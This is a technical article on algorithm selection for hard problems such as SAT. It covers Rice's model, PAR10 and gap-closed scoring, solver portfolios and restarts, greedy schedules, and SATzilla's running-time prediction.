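# Algorithm selection: solver portfolios, per-instance prediction and reliability

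## The problem, its parts and how a selector is scored

Algorithm selection is the task of choosing which of several available algorithms to run on each input to a computational problem. It is needed because on most hard problems no single algorithm is best for every input. A method that finishes in a second on one input may take days on another that a different method solves quickly. Computer scientists have worked on algorithm selection since the 1970s, mainly for programs that solve logical formulas, make plans or optimise. Since about 2023 the task has also arisen for language models, where a program called a router decides which model answers each prompt.

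The 2014 SAT Competition illustrates how much can depend on the choice of program. SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. It is NP-complete, and in practice nobody knows a method that is fast on every formula, but engineers still need answers, for instance to verify a chip design or draw up a schedule. Under the rules of the SAT Competition (2014), each program had 5,000 seconds of processor time per formula, and the organisers ranked programs by the number of formulas they solved. In the track for formulas from practical applications, 35 programs competed on 300 formulas. The best program, Lingeling, solved 77%, according to Bischl, Kerschke and colleagues (2015), in *ASlib*. Choosing the right one of the 35 programs for each formula would have solved 92%, or about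 45 more formulas. The rules allowed at most two solving engines in each program, so the entries were not already mixtures of many methods.

The pattern seen among the programs of 2014 was still present in 2025. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overall winner among 26 sequential programs solved 327 of 400 formulas. But a different program, CaDiCaL, came first on the formulas that no assignment can make true, solving 161 to the overall winner's 154. This tendency of different algorithms to do well on different inputs is usually called complementarity.

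### Rice's model

The problem owes its standard form to John Rice, a computer scientist at Purdue University. Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, a 77-page technical report that reappeared as a book chapter in 1976, described it with four spaces:

- The problem space contains every input that might turn up. Later authors call one such input an instance; for SAT, an instance is one formula.
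- The feature space contains the numbers that describe an instance before anyone solves it, such as how many variables and clauses a formula has.
- The algorithm space contains the algorithms on offer. People in the field often call them solvers, and a fixed set of them a portfolio.
- The performance space contains the results of running an algorithm on an instance, for example seconds of running time or the accuracy of an answer.

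The unknown in the model is the selection mapping, which takes the features of an instance and returns an algorithm. A selector is a program that computes such a mapping. Rice allowed performance to consist of several numbers, such as accuracy and time, and added a norm, a rule that combines them into one number, because the best algorithm is undefined until someone decides how to trade accuracy against time.

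The mapping takes only an instance's features as input, so two formulas with identical features get the same solver. If they need different solvers, any selector using those features will be wrong on one of them, however much data was used to build it.

Bischl and colleagues give a modern version of the definition. There is a set of instances $\mathcal{I}$ with a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over it, a set of algorithms $\mathcal{A}$, and a measure $m(i,a)$ of how algorithm $a$ performs on instance $i$. If $m$ is a cost, such as running time, the problem is to find the selector $s$ that minimises

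$$\mathbb{E}_{i \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,m(i, s(i))\,],$$

the expected cost of running the selected algorithm on an instance drawn from the distribution. Time spent on computing features belongs in the cost too.

A selector is good or bad only relative to the distribution of instances it will meet, and one that is excellent on chip-verification formulas may be useless on random ones. Researchers don't know this distribution and work from a sample, usually some hundreds or thousands of instances on which they have run every solver. Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, write the objective as a sum over such a set. A low sum on the sample implies good expected performance on later instances only if they resemble the sample. A mismatch between the two is called distribution shift.

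Algorithm selection is a meta-problem because its answers are algorithms. A selector chooses which program will try to solve a formula, but doesn't solve it itself. Selectors are also algorithms with their own strengths and weaknesses, and Lindauer and colleagues note that as the number of selection systems grew, users had to choose which selector to use.

### Two neighbouring problems

Per-instance selection differs from the simpler task of choosing one algorithm for every instance, which Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) call per-set selection in *Automated Algorithm Selection*. Per-set selection needs no features. One runs all the candidates on a set of instances that seems representative, compares their averages and keeps the best. Solver competitions largely do this, and Kerschke and colleagues observe that people often treat a competition's winner as the single best algorithm for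 the problem. But other solvers may succeed where the winner fails. When Lingeling won in 2014, other entrants could solve about 45 of the formulas it failed on.

The other neighbouring problem is parameter tuning, or algorithm configuration, which starts from one algorithm with adjustable settings and looks for the settings that perform best on a set of instances. Formally, every combination of settings could count as a separate algorithm, which would make tuning per-set selection from an enormous portfolio. In practice, the size makes it a different problem. A typical portfolio has between a handful and a few dozen solvers, while Bischl and colleagues estimate that a solver with tens or hundreds of parameters often has more than $10^{50}$ configurations. Nobody can run them all, and a tuning method has to make new, time-consuming runs of each configuration it evaluates. Researchers studying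 selection can instead work from a stored table of running times.

Tuning and selection also combine well, because tuning can produce configurations specialized for particular kinds of instance, and a selector can then choose among them. In one data set from ASlib, a shared library of selection benchmarks, all eleven solvers in the portfolio are configurations of one program, clasp.

### Scoring a selector

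Suppose three solvers, A, B and C, have 100 seconds each for four instances. The table gives their running times in seconds. It also has columns for an imaginary selector that always picks the fastest solver and for two fallible selectors, ACAA and BCBC, each named after the solvers it chooses on the four instances, in order.

| Instance | A | B | C | Oracle | ACAA | BCBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
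| 1 | 10 | 90 | timeout | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | timeout | 50 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | timeout | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | timeout | timeout | 30 | 30 | timeout | 30 |
| PAR10 | 507.5 | 295 | 508.75 | 16.25 | 258.75 | 41.25 |
| Gap closed | −76% | 0% | −77% | 100% | 13% | 91% |

A run that hits the 100-second limit would have taken at least that long, but its exact running time is unknown and can't be averaged. PAR10, the penalised average running time with a factor of ten, counts each timeout as ten times the limit, here 1,000 seconds. Solver B therefore scores (90 + 50 + 40 + 1,000) / 4 = 295. Solvers A and C each time out twice and score a little over 500.

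B is therefore the single best solver. It has the best average, so it is the sensible choice for anyone who has to run the same solver every time, although it is not the fastest on any of the four instances. A hypothetical perfect selector, called the oracle or, in many papers, the virtual best solver, scores 16.25. The gap between B's 295 and the oracle's 16.25 is the most that selection could gain with this portfolio. Kerschke and colleagues explain that for this gap to be large, different solvers must be best on different instances and quite poor on the others.

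The standard score for a selector is the share of this distance that it covers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{single best} - \text{selector}}{\text{single best} - \text{oracle}}$$

A selector that equals the oracle scores 100%, and one that only matches the single best solver scores 0%. A negative score means that always running the single best solver would have been better. Lindauer and colleagues instead report the fraction of the gap that remains, so 0.3 in their results means that 70% of the gap was closed. Kerschke and colleagues report that the best selectors for combinatorial problems, as of 2018, scored between 25% and 96%, depending on the problem.

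Selector ACAA picks the fastest solver on three of the four instances but closes only 13% of the gap ((295 − 258.75) / 278.75). Selector BCBC picks the fastest solver on only two but closes 91%, because its mistakes lose much less time. BCBC loses 80 seconds on the first instance by running B where A was faster, and 20 seconds on the third. ACAA's one mistake is on the fourth instance, where it runs A, which reaches the time limit, although C needs only 30 seconds. Under PAR10, that mistake adds 970 seconds.

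A selector should therefore be judged by how much performance its errors lose, not by how many errors it makes. Lindauer and colleagues give this as the reason selection is more than an ordinary classification task. Instances carry different weights because the choice of solver hardly matters when all of them finish in about the same time, but matters a great deal when all but one time out. Training a classifier only to name the fastest solver as often as possible would favor ACAA.

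### How much a timeout should cost

The 13% and the 91% depend on the factor of ten, which is a convention. The SAT Competition now uses a factor of two, and its *Competition Tracks* page keeps that rule for 2026. With a factor of two, ACAA closes 46% of the gap in the table and BCBC closes 68%. If a timeout counts only as the 100 seconds it used, A replaces B as the single best solver and ACAA comes out ahead, with 58% against 39% for BCBC. The order of the two selectors changes when a timeout counts as 1.3 times the limit. The choice between them depends on how much an answer is worth, which is a judgement, and anyone who thinks an unsolved instance is clearly worse than a slow one will prefer BCBC.

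Dropping the penalty and the time limit and comparing true average running times does not help. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) illustrates why with two algorithms and 100 problems. The first algorithm solves 99 of the problems in a second each, then works on the last for ten days without success. The second spends ten days on every problem and solves none. Almost everybody would prefer the first, but its true average could still be worse, since its last run might need a hundred years while each of the second algorithm's runs might have been about to finish. A plain average depends on how long the unfinished runs would have taken, which is impractical to measure.

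Graham and colleagues also object to penalty factors, which are arbitrary and, when above one, can make a solver's score improve merely because the limit rises. Solver B in the table, for example, would score 422.5 with a limit of 80 seconds but scores 295 with a limit of 100. They propose starting from the user's preferences instead. From six axioms about which running times a person would prefer, they prove that the person must rank algorithms by the average of some utility function, which falls as the running time grows and reaches zero when the person would give up. The utility of an answer after $t$ seconds is the probability $p$ at which the person would find that answer exactly as good as a gamble that gives an instant answer with probability $p$ and no answer otherwise.

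PAR10 counts a timeout as ten times the time limit, so someone whose preferences match it would regard an answer just before the limit as equal to a 90% chance of an instant answer and a 10% chance of none. With a factor of two, the chances would be 50% each. For a hospital rota that must be ready by Monday morning, a factor closer to ten than to two is probably appropriate.

### What happens with real selectors

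The choice of score can reverse rankings in real evaluations too. In *On the evaluation of (meta-)solver approaches*, Amadini, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2022) rescored their own earlier results for six selectors on fifteen data sets. By gap closed, ASAP came first and a selector that used a random forest (a model that pools the predictions of many decision trees) came last. The two swapped places under the scoring rule of the MiniZinc Challenge, a contest for constraint solvers. That rule compares entrants pair by pair on every instance and gives more points to the quicker one.

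ASAP solved more instances than the random forest, but in a direct comparison the random forest was faster on 11,983 instances and ASAP on 3,618. The random forest's wins were often on easy instances, where the margin was small. When Amadini and colleagues treated small differences in running time as ties, the random forest kept its lead until they ignored differences of up to 103 seconds. They think it fair to call ASAP the better selector, which seems right for anyone who needs the hard instances solved. The example of ACAA and BCBC showed the same thing on a smaller scale.

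They also found a weakness in gap closed. The score cannot exceed 100% but has no lower limit, and when the single best solver is close to the oracle, the formula divides by a very small number. On one data set of travelling-salesman problems, the single best solver solved 99.65% of the instances that the oracle could solve. The random forest solved more than 90% of the set but scored −1,916%. That result lowered its average over the fifteen data sets to −121%; without it the average is 7%. Leaving out the same data set changes ASAP's average only from 62% to 64%. An average of gap closed over several problems is therefore of little use without the figures for each problem.

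An evaluation should pick the single best solver on the training instances, which the selector also learned from, and then compare the two on fresh instances. Picking it on the test instances gives the baseline information that the selector didn't have and makes selectors look worse than they are. Amadini and colleagues recount that the organisers of a 2017 contest for selectors first picked it on the test instances and later had to amend the results.

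Computing features also takes time, so Bischl and colleagues add it to the running time of whichever solver the selector picks, then check again whether the total exceeds the limit. Suppose the features take 12 seconds in the four-instance table. Selector BCBC now times out on the first instance, because B needs 90 seconds on top of those 12, and its share of the gap drops from 91% to 6%. Real features can take much longer. Lindauer and colleagues report that some take more than half of the total time budget on industrial SAT formulas.

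The oracle has no such overhead, which is one reason real selectors fall short of it. Another is that many solvers make random choices as they search, so the fastest of many single runs is sometimes just lucky, which no selector could have foreseen. Lindauer and colleagues point out that the oracle is equivalent to starting every solver in the portfolio at once, each on its own processor, and stopping at the first answer. This achieves the oracle's running time without features or predictions.

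## From 1997: running several solvers instead of one

Running every solver at once also works on a single processor. The operating system can switch rapidly among the solvers, giving each an equal share of the time, and stop them all when one finds the answer. With k solvers, each runs at 1/k of its normal speed, so an instance takes k times as long as its fastest solver would need alone. On optimisation problems, where a solver keeps improving its answer, the portfolio returns the best solution any member has found so far, as Kerschke and colleagues explain.

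In the four-instance table of the opening section, the fastest solver for each instance takes 10, 5, 20 and 30 seconds. If A, B and C share one processor equally, the answers arrive after 30, 15, 60 and 90 seconds. The average is 48.75 seconds, which closes 88% of the gap. Selector BCBC closed 91% and selector ACAA 13%, but both had to choose a solver for each instance, while time-sharing needs no features or training.

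This result depends on the fourth instance, which finishes only 10 seconds before the limit. If C needed 35 seconds for it instead of 30, the portfolio would need 105 seconds and time out, and the share of the gap closed would drop from 88% to 7%. When k solvers share a processor equally, the portfolio times out on every instance whose fastest solver needs more than 1/k of the time limit.

Every extra solver therefore slows down the rest. Adding a fourth that is never the fastest would raise the time on the last instance to 120 seconds and leave only 4% of the gap closed. B is the single best solver, but it is never the fastest on any instance, so its time in a shared portfolio is wasted. Without B, A and C finish in 20, 10, 40 and 60 seconds and close 94% of the gap.

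### Risk and return

The standard reference for running solvers side by side is a 1997 article by Bernardo Huberman, Rajan Lukose and Tad Hogg, who took their reasoning from finance. An investor who spreads money over several shares can reduce risk without giving up much return, if the shares don't all fall together. For solvers, average running time replaces return, and the standard deviation of running time measures risk.

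Two of the three set out the method in a patent for Xerox. Huberman and Lukose, in *Method and system for efficiently allocating resources for solving computationally hard problems*, consider two solvers whose running times $t_1$ and $t_2$ are random. The first gets a fraction $f_1$ of the processor and the second gets the rest, $f_2 = 1 - f_1$. The pair finishes after

$$t = \min\left(\frac{t_1}{f_1}, \frac{t_2}{f_2}\right).$$

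Each choice of $f_1$ gives an average and a standard deviation. Some choices are worse on both than another choice, so there is no reason to use them. The remaining choices form the efficient frontier, a term from finance, along which a lower average comes with a higher standard deviation.

The pair gains most when the two solvers are slow on different instances. Suppose each solver takes 1 second on half the instances and 100 seconds on the other half, an average of 50.5 seconds, and they share the processor equally. If each is fast exactly where the other is slow, every instance takes 2 seconds. If both are slow on the same instances, sharing doubles the average to 101 seconds. If their running times are independent, both are slow on a quarter of the instances and the average is 51.5 seconds, so sharing gains nothing. Huberman and Lukose calculated frontiers for correlations between 0.42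 and −0.42 and found that time and risk both fell as the correlation became more negative.

In the independent case, unequal shares can make running both solvers worthwhile. If one solver gets 90% of the processor and the other 10%, the average drops to 31 seconds and the standard deviation drops from 49.5 to 46.5. Giving up 10% hardly slows the main solver, and it lets the other solver finish a quick run in 10 seconds when the main one is stuck.

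Huberman and Lukose found something similar in an experiment on graph colouring, where a program must give each of 100 points one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Their program made some of its choices at random, and they timed 10,000 runs on one graph. When two copies shared a processor, the splits on the efficient frontier had one copy using between 1.3% and 6.0% of it. They then used the 1.3% split on twenty other randomly chosen graphs, and on average speed improved by 22% and risk fell by 10%. The test was small, but the split had not been fitted to any of those graphs.

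### Many copies of one solver

With a separate processor for each solver, the reason for the gain is easy to write down. The portfolio is still running at time $t$ only if every member is, so for independent running times

$$P(\text{portfolio} > t) = P(t_1 > t) \times P(t_2 > t) \times \dots \times P(t_k > t).$$

If each of ten solvers has a 50% chance of needing more than a minute, the chance that all ten do is about one in a thousand. The solvers can be copies of one program, as long as each copy makes its own random choices.

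In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, a 1997 paper that went online in 2013, Gomes and Selman (2013) tested this on the puzzle of filling a 20-by-20 grid with 20 symbols so that each symbol occurs once in every row and column. They used versions of a backtracking solver, which fills in one cell after another and undoes its latest choices when they lead to a contradiction. One version was steady, while another was more likely to finish within the first five backtracks but fell behind on longer runs.

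With two processors, running two copies of the steady version gave both the lowest average and the lowest risk. With five, replacing two of the steady copies with the version that was good at finishing early gave a better average at slightly higher risk. With twenty, using only the version that was good at finishing early gave the best results on both measures. Only one copy has to finish early, and a solver with a 10% chance of finishing almost at once has an 88% chance of doing so in at least one of twenty independent runs.

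The best solver to run alone may therefore be the wrong one to run many copies of. But on grids with more cells already filled in, Gomes and Selman found that the steady version was ahead at every point in the run, and combining it with the others gained nothing. They suspect that this happens often, since people tune solvers heavily for particular kinds of problem.

### Heavy tails and restarts

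Repetition can bring such large gains because a single program's running time can vary enormously on the same instance. Gomes (2001), in *Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research*, reprints three papers written with Selman and others that measured this variation. In one experiment, they ran a randomised solver repeatedly on the same grid puzzle. The median run needed a single backtrack, but the average never settled because occasional runs took so long that they shifted it to a new level.

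A distribution with this property has a heavy tail. For long times $t$, the chance that a run is still going follows a power law,

$$P(T > t) \approx C\,t^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants. In more familiar distributions, the chance of a very long run shrinks exponentially. Under a power law, doubling the time only multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is below 2, the variance is infinite, and if it is below 1, so is the average. For a timetable in which 12 sports teams all play each other, Gomes and colleagues estimated an $\alpha$ of 0.7, so allowing twice as much time removes only 38% of the runs that are still unfinished. A real solver of this kind does finish eventually, so its true average is finite, but on a hard instance the upper bound is too large to matter in practice.

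A run in the tail is usually stuck in a part of the search far from any solution. The remedy is to stop it after a fixed number of steps, the cutoff, and start again with new random choices. If each run fails to finish before the cutoff with probability $q$, then $m$ runs all fail with probability $q^m$, which shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows, so the heavy tail disappears. For the solver that randomly takes either 1 second or 100 on each run, restarting after every second cuts the average time from 50.5 seconds to 2.

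Gomes reports that on one grid puzzle, the solver failed in about 70% of runs when it had 300 backtracks and no restarts. When it split the same 300 backtracks into 75 runs of 4, restarting after each, the failure rate was about 0.01%. This implies that each short run had about a 12% chance of success. Letting a single run continue from 4 backtracks to 300 raised that chance only to about 30%.

Restarts also worked on problems closer to practical use. Satz, then one of the fastest SAT solvers, took 108 minutes to solve a logistics problem in its original form, but an average of 95 seconds with random choices and restarts. On a circuit-design problem, the same changes cut the time from more than 24 hours to 165 seconds. These times used cutoffs that the researchers had found by experimenting on the same problems. On the logistics problem, the solver needed an average total of 1,861 backtracks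 with a cutoff of 16 and more than 300,000 with a cutoff of 128,000, and it never succeeded with a cutoff of 2. Someone facing a new problem has to find a good cutoff by trial and error.

Restarts help little where there is no heavy tail. On a block-stacking problem, they only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23. Gomes and colleagues also found no heavy tails on grid puzzles without a solution. To show that a puzzle has no solution, a solver has to rule out every possibility, however lucky its early choices are.

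### Fixed schedules

Time-sharing treats every solver the same throughout the run. A fixed schedule instead sets which solver runs when and for how long, and is the same for every instance. It uses past running times but ignores the features of the instance, so it is still not a selector.

For the four instances in the table, a good schedule runs C for 5 seconds, then A for 20, then resumes C for another 25, without running B at all. It solves them after 15, 5, 25 and 50 seconds, which closes 97% of the gap, compared with 88% for equal sharing.

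Finding the best schedule is hard when there are many solvers. Streeter, Golovin and Smith (2007), in *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online*, show why with a simplified case in which a solver either solves an instance in one second or never does. A schedule is then an order of solvers, and each instance is solved by the first solver in the order that can handle it. Finding the order with the shortest average solution time is called min-sum set cover. It is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing an average less than four times the best possible. An exact method exists for small portfolios, but its running time grows roughly as $k\,n^{k+1}$ for $k$ solvers and $n$ instances. With ten solvers and a thousand instances, that is about $10^{34}$ steps.

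Streeter and colleagues propose a greedy method instead. At each point it considers every solver and every length of time, and picks the combination that solves the most remaining instances per second. In the table, it begins as follows:

- C solves one instance in 5 seconds, a rate of 0.2 per second. No other solver exceeds 0.1, so C runs first, for 5 seconds.
- Of the remaining three instances, A solves two in 20 seconds, a rate of 0.1. Continuing C would solve one in 25 seconds, a rate of 0.04. A runs next.
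- Only the fourth instance is left, and C solves it after its further 25 seconds.

This is the schedule given above, and no other schedule has a lower average on these four instances. The greedy method doesn't always find the best schedule, but Streeter and colleagues prove that its average is never more than four times the lowest possible. Guaranteeing a smaller factor is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

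A second guarantee concerns the number of instances solved by a deadline. Streeter and Golovin, in *An Online Algorithm for Maximizing Submodular Functions*, prove that the greedy schedule solves at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) as many instances as the best schedule, for any deadline that falls at the end of one of the greedy schedule's time slices. The proof uses diminishing returns, meaning that a given run adds less to a schedule that has already solved more. Suppose the greedy schedule is $g$ instances behind what the best schedule achieves in $T$ seconds. Adding the best schedule would gain at least $g$ instances in $T$ seconds, so some run in it gains at least $g/T$ per second. The greedy method picks a run at least that good. The shortfall therefore shrinks by at least a fraction $1/T$ per second, and after $T$ seconds at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of the original shortfall is left. Again,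 Streeter and Golovin show that guaranteeing a larger fraction is NP-hard.

Both guarantees describe the worst case, and a factor of four would be a poor result in practice. Streeter and colleagues also tested the method on published running times from a 2006 planning competition, in which programs search for sequences of actions that reach a goal. They used cross-validation, building the schedule on some problems and evaluating it on the others. SATPLAN and Maxplan were the two strongest of the six planners.

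| Method | Average processor time (seconds) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy schedule | 407 | 97 |
| SATPLAN alone | 507 | 83 |
| Maxplan alone | 641 | 88 |
| Equal time-sharing | 1,244 | 89 |

Equal sharing solved slightly more problems than any single planner but took well over twice as long as SATPLAN. The greedy schedule solved more problems in less time. When Streeter and colleagues built and tested the schedule on the same problems, it solved 98, only one more than it solved on unfamiliar problems from the same competition.

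That need not hold for small training sets. They also give a formula for how many training instances are enough for every possible schedule's training average to be close to its true average. For three solvers with a limit of 100 seconds each, the formula requires about 7,900 instances to get within 10 seconds with 95% confidence. This is a cautious figure, and a schedule will often do well with far fewer. But the formula applies only if later instances come from the same distribution, so distribution shift can also affect a fixed schedule, though not through misleading features.

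In 2011, Fast Downward Stone Soup won the International Planning Competition's track for optimal plans, where a planner must find a plan of the lowest possible cost. It ran several search methods from the Fast Downward planning system one after another, using the same fixed schedule for every task. Its designers described a simple procedure for building such a schedule, which starts with no time for any method, tries giving one more time slice to each in turn, keeps the change that most improves the results on a training set, and repeats until the time limit is used up. This resembles the greedy method, except that all slices have the same length, so it can overlook a solver that needs two more slices before it solves anything new.

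Schedules have remained useful alongside selectors, many of which first run a short one to catch easy instances.

### Building a complementary portfolio

All these methods require a set of solvers. Kotthoff (2012), in *Algorithm Selection for Combinatorial Search Problems*, distinguishes static portfolios, whose members a designer fixes in advance, from dynamic ones, whose members can change from problem to problem. Choosing the solvers with the best average performance is a poor way to build a static portfolio, because they may all succeed on the same instances.

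A better one is to add, at each step, the solver with the largest marginal contribution, the one that most improves the current portfolio. Suppose the portfolio in the table contains only A, which has a PAR10 of 507.5. Adding B lowers the oracle's score to 270, while adding C lowers it to 16.25. On its own, B is far better than C (295 against 508.75), but C solves both instances on which A fails.

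Hydra, a system that researchers at the University of British Columbia introduced in 2010, uses this principle to produce new solvers. It creates the first member by tuning one program for the best average performance. It then tunes the program again, scoring each candidate on each instance by its own running time or the current portfolio's, whichever is shorter. Poor performance where the portfolio is already good doesn't hurt a candidate's score, so the tuning concentrates on instances where the portfolio is weak. Hydra adds the best candidate to the portfolio and repeats the process. The score is calculated as if each instance were always sent to the right member. With a poor selector, or when members share time equally, adding a specialist may make the portfolio slower overall.

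Marginal contribution is less suitable for giving credit to solvers already in a portfolio. Two identical solvers each contribute nothing, because the other can take over, even if losing both would make the score much worse. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids this. Solvers are added one by one to an empty portfolio, and each solver's credit is the amount it improves the score when added, averaged over all possible orders. Identical solvers then share the credit equally.

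The next table applies three measures to A, B and C. The figures show how much each solver lowers the oracle's score, starting from an empty portfolio, which times out on everything and has a PAR10 of 1,000.

| Solver | Joining first | Joining last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 492.5 | 25 | 258.75 |
| B | 705 | 0 | 352.5 |
| C | 491.25 | 253.75 | 372.5 |

B ranks first by how well each solver does on its own, last by what each adds to the other two, and second by Shapley value. The middle column is the relevant one for deciding which solver to drop, and B's contribution there is zero. The Shapley value is fairer for dividing a prize among the solvers' developers, because B would be valuable in any portfolio that lacked A or C.

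## 2003 to 2013: SATzilla predicts each solver's running time

Researchers at the University of British Columbia first entered SATzilla in the SAT Competition in 2003. Unlike a fixed schedule, which treats every instance alike, SATzilla computes features of each formula, uses them to predict how long each of its solvers would take, and runs the one with the shortest predicted time.

Predicting running times, rather than just which solver is fastest, lets a selector distinguish mistakes that waste a lot of time, like ACAA's in the opening section, from those that waste little. Two solvers with similar predicted times are nearly interchangeable, while one with a very long predicted time is best avoided.

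### Preparing the selector and running it

Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008) describe the version of SATzilla that competed in 2007. They began with 4,811 formulas from earlier competitions, in three categories: random formulas, handmade ones designed to be hard, and industrial ones. They chose seven solvers by hand, each the best on some group of formulas, and ran them with a limit of 1,200 seconds. They discarded the roughly 32% of formulas that none of the seven could solve within that limit. They used 40% of the rest to fit their models, 30% (the validation set) to make design decisions, and 30% for the final test.

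Many formulas are so easy that computing features would take longer than solving them. SATzilla therefore starts by running a short fixed schedule of solvers, called pre-solvers. On random formulas, March_dl04 ran for 5 seconds and solved 48%. SAPS then ran for 2 seconds and solved 29% of the rest. SAPS is a local search solver, which starts from some assignment of true and false to the variables and keeps changing one variable at a time to satisfy more of the formula. It can find a solution quickly but can never prove that there is none. The two solvers made a good pair because their running times had almost no correlation (0.12). Pre-solving also lets the researchers fit the models to the harder formulas alone.

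For some formulas, computing the features fails or takes too long. SATzilla then uses a backup solver, the one that did best on such formulas in the validation set. When a new formula arrives, the whole procedure is:

1. Run each pre-solver for its few seconds, and stop if one succeeds.
2. Compute the features. If this fails or takes more than 60 seconds, run the backup solver.
3. Predict the running time of every solver in the portfolio.
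4. Run the solver with the shortest prediction. If it crashes, run the next best.

On a typical random formula, the first two steps use about 10 of the 1,200 seconds. A crash in the fourth step triggers a fallback, but a slow run does not. Bischl and colleagues call the inability to recover from a poor choice the main disadvantage of selecting a single solver.

### The features and their cost

SAT solvers read a formula as a list of clauses. Each clause contains some variables, plain or negated, and at least one of them must hold. SATzilla used 48 features, from a set of 84 that members of the team had helped to design earlier:

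- **Size:** the number of variables, the number of clauses and the ratio between them.
- **Structure:** statistics about how the variables and clauses are connected, such as how evenly the variables are spread over the clauses.
- **Clause types:** the balance between plain and negated variables, the share of clauses with two or three variables, and the share of Horn clauses, which have at most one plain variable. Formulas made up entirely of Horn clauses are easy to solve.
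- **Probing:** measurements from short trial runs. A second of backtracking search shows how many further assignments follow automatically from the first few choices, and gives an estimate of the size of the search. Two seconds of local search show how many steps it takes to reach its best point and how much each step gains.

Even a feature that is quick to compute, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, can be informative. Balint, Belov and colleagues explain in *Overview and Analysis of the SAT Challenge 2012 Solver Competition* that large random formulas with three variables per clause are almost always satisfiable if this ratio is below about 4.27, and almost always unsatisfiable if it is above. The hardest formulas have ratios near that value.

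The trial runs account for nearly all of the 3 seconds that SATzilla needed to compute the features of an average random formula. Some industrial formulas needed up to 1,200 seconds, so Xu and colleagues set the 60-second limit, which 19% of industrial formulas exceeded. In a later version, SATzilla sent 29% of the industrial formulas that the pre-solvers had not solved to the backup solver without making a prediction.

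### Fitting a running-time model

SATzilla has a separate model for each solver. Each model predicts $y = \log r$, the logarithm of the solver's running time $r$, because running times range from milliseconds to weeks. If the models predicted seconds instead, the error on one very long run could outweigh the errors on hundreds of short ones. With logarithms, predicting 10 seconds for a run of 20 is as large an error as predicting 500 for a run of 1,000.

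Features that are uninformative or nearly duplicate one another can make predictions worse, so the first step is forward selection. It starts with no features, adds the one that most reduces cross-validation error, and repeats. The next step, quadratic expansion, adds the square of each selected feature and the product of every pair, so that the effect of one feature can depend on another. Ten features give 55 such terms. A second round of forward selection picks the final list, $\phi(x) = [\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_d(x)]$, for a formula with features $x$.

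The prediction is a weighted sum, $w^\top \phi(x)$, and ridge regression finds the weights $w$. Let $\Phi$ be the table of these terms, with one row per training formula, and let $y$ now be the list of measured log running times. Ridge regression minimises

$$\lVert y - \Phi w \rVert^2 + \delta \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights. The solution is

$$w = (\delta I + \Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1}\, \Phi^\top y,$$

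where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\delta$ is a small constant, here 0.001. Without the penalty, two nearly identical terms could receive huge weights of opposite sign that cancel out on the training formulas but not on new ones. Xu and colleagues had tried more elaborate methods in earlier work, including Gaussian processes and support vector machines, but the predictions did not improve enough to justify the extra computation.

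Runs that reach the time limit are a difficulty here too. Leaving them out would remove exactly the formulas on which a solver does badly. Recording them as 1,200 seconds would make a solver that needs a week look like one that needs 20 minutes. Both make slow solvers look too fast, and in the team's earlier experiments both gave significantly worse models than a method that Schmee and Hahn published in 1979. It works as follows:

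1. Fit a model as if every cut-off run had finished exactly at the limit.
2. For each cut-off run, replace the limit with the running time that the model now expects, given that the run takes longer than the limit.
3. Fit the model again with the new values, and repeat the last two steps until the values stop changing.

Suppose the first model predicts 1,200 seconds for a run that was cut off at 1,200 seconds, and its predictions are typically wrong by a factor of about three. The true time must lie in the upper half of the model's range of plausible times. The average of that half, on the logarithmic scale, is about 3,000 seconds, which becomes the new value.

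### Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas

The team had found earlier that even simple models predict running time well when they cover only satisfiable or only unsatisfiable formulas. But whether a formula is satisfiable isn't known until it is solved, so SATzilla uses a classifier to estimate, from the formula's features, the probability $s$ that it is satisfiable. The more likely answer was correct for 94% of random formulas, 92% of industrial ones and 70% of handmade ones.

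Each solver then has two models, with weights $w_{\text{sat}}$ and $w_{\text{unsat}}$, and SATzilla mixes their predictions:

$$\hat{y} = p\, w_{\text{sat}}^\top \phi(x) + (1-p)\, w_{\text{unsat}}^\top \phi(x), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v^\top [x;\, s]}}.$$

The mixing weight $p$ depends on the features and on $s$, and the parameters $v$ minimise the squared error on the training formulas. Using only the model that the classifier rates most likely would ignore the consequences of a wrong choice.

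Averaging logarithms can still understate the risk of a long run. Suppose one solver would need 1 second if the formula is satisfiable and 1,000 seconds if it is not, and $p$ is one half. The mixed prediction is about 32 seconds. SATzilla would prefer this solver to one that needs 50 seconds either way, although the first takes about 500 seconds on average. This is a poor choice for anyone who wants to avoid long runs. A later version predicts the score that a solver would earn in the competition, which avoids the problem if the score reflects what the user cares about.

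### Why dropping a solver can help

The last preparation step is to decide which solvers to keep. Seven candidates allow only 127 possible portfolios, so Xu and colleagues tried them all on the validation set. The best portfolio for random formulas had three solvers, the best for handmade formulas had five, and the best for industrial formulas had four.

Adding a solver to the portfolio never makes an oracle worse, but it can make a selector with imperfect predictions worse. The selector picks the solver with the shortest predicted running time, so it tends to choose solvers whose times it underestimates. Suppose a new solver is the fastest on 5 of 100 formulas and saves 100 seconds on each. On two others, the prediction is far too short, and the solver runs for the full 1,200 seconds where another would have needed 100. In total, the selector saves 500 seconds and loses 2,200.

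Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2012) saw a small effect of this kind in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, when they removed solvers one at a time from a 2011 version of SATzilla. Without the solver Adaptg2wsat11, the oracle solved 0.2% fewer of the random formulas, but SATzilla solved 0.4% more. SATzilla's gain is only about two formulas out of 492, so it may be chance.

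### Medals and tests

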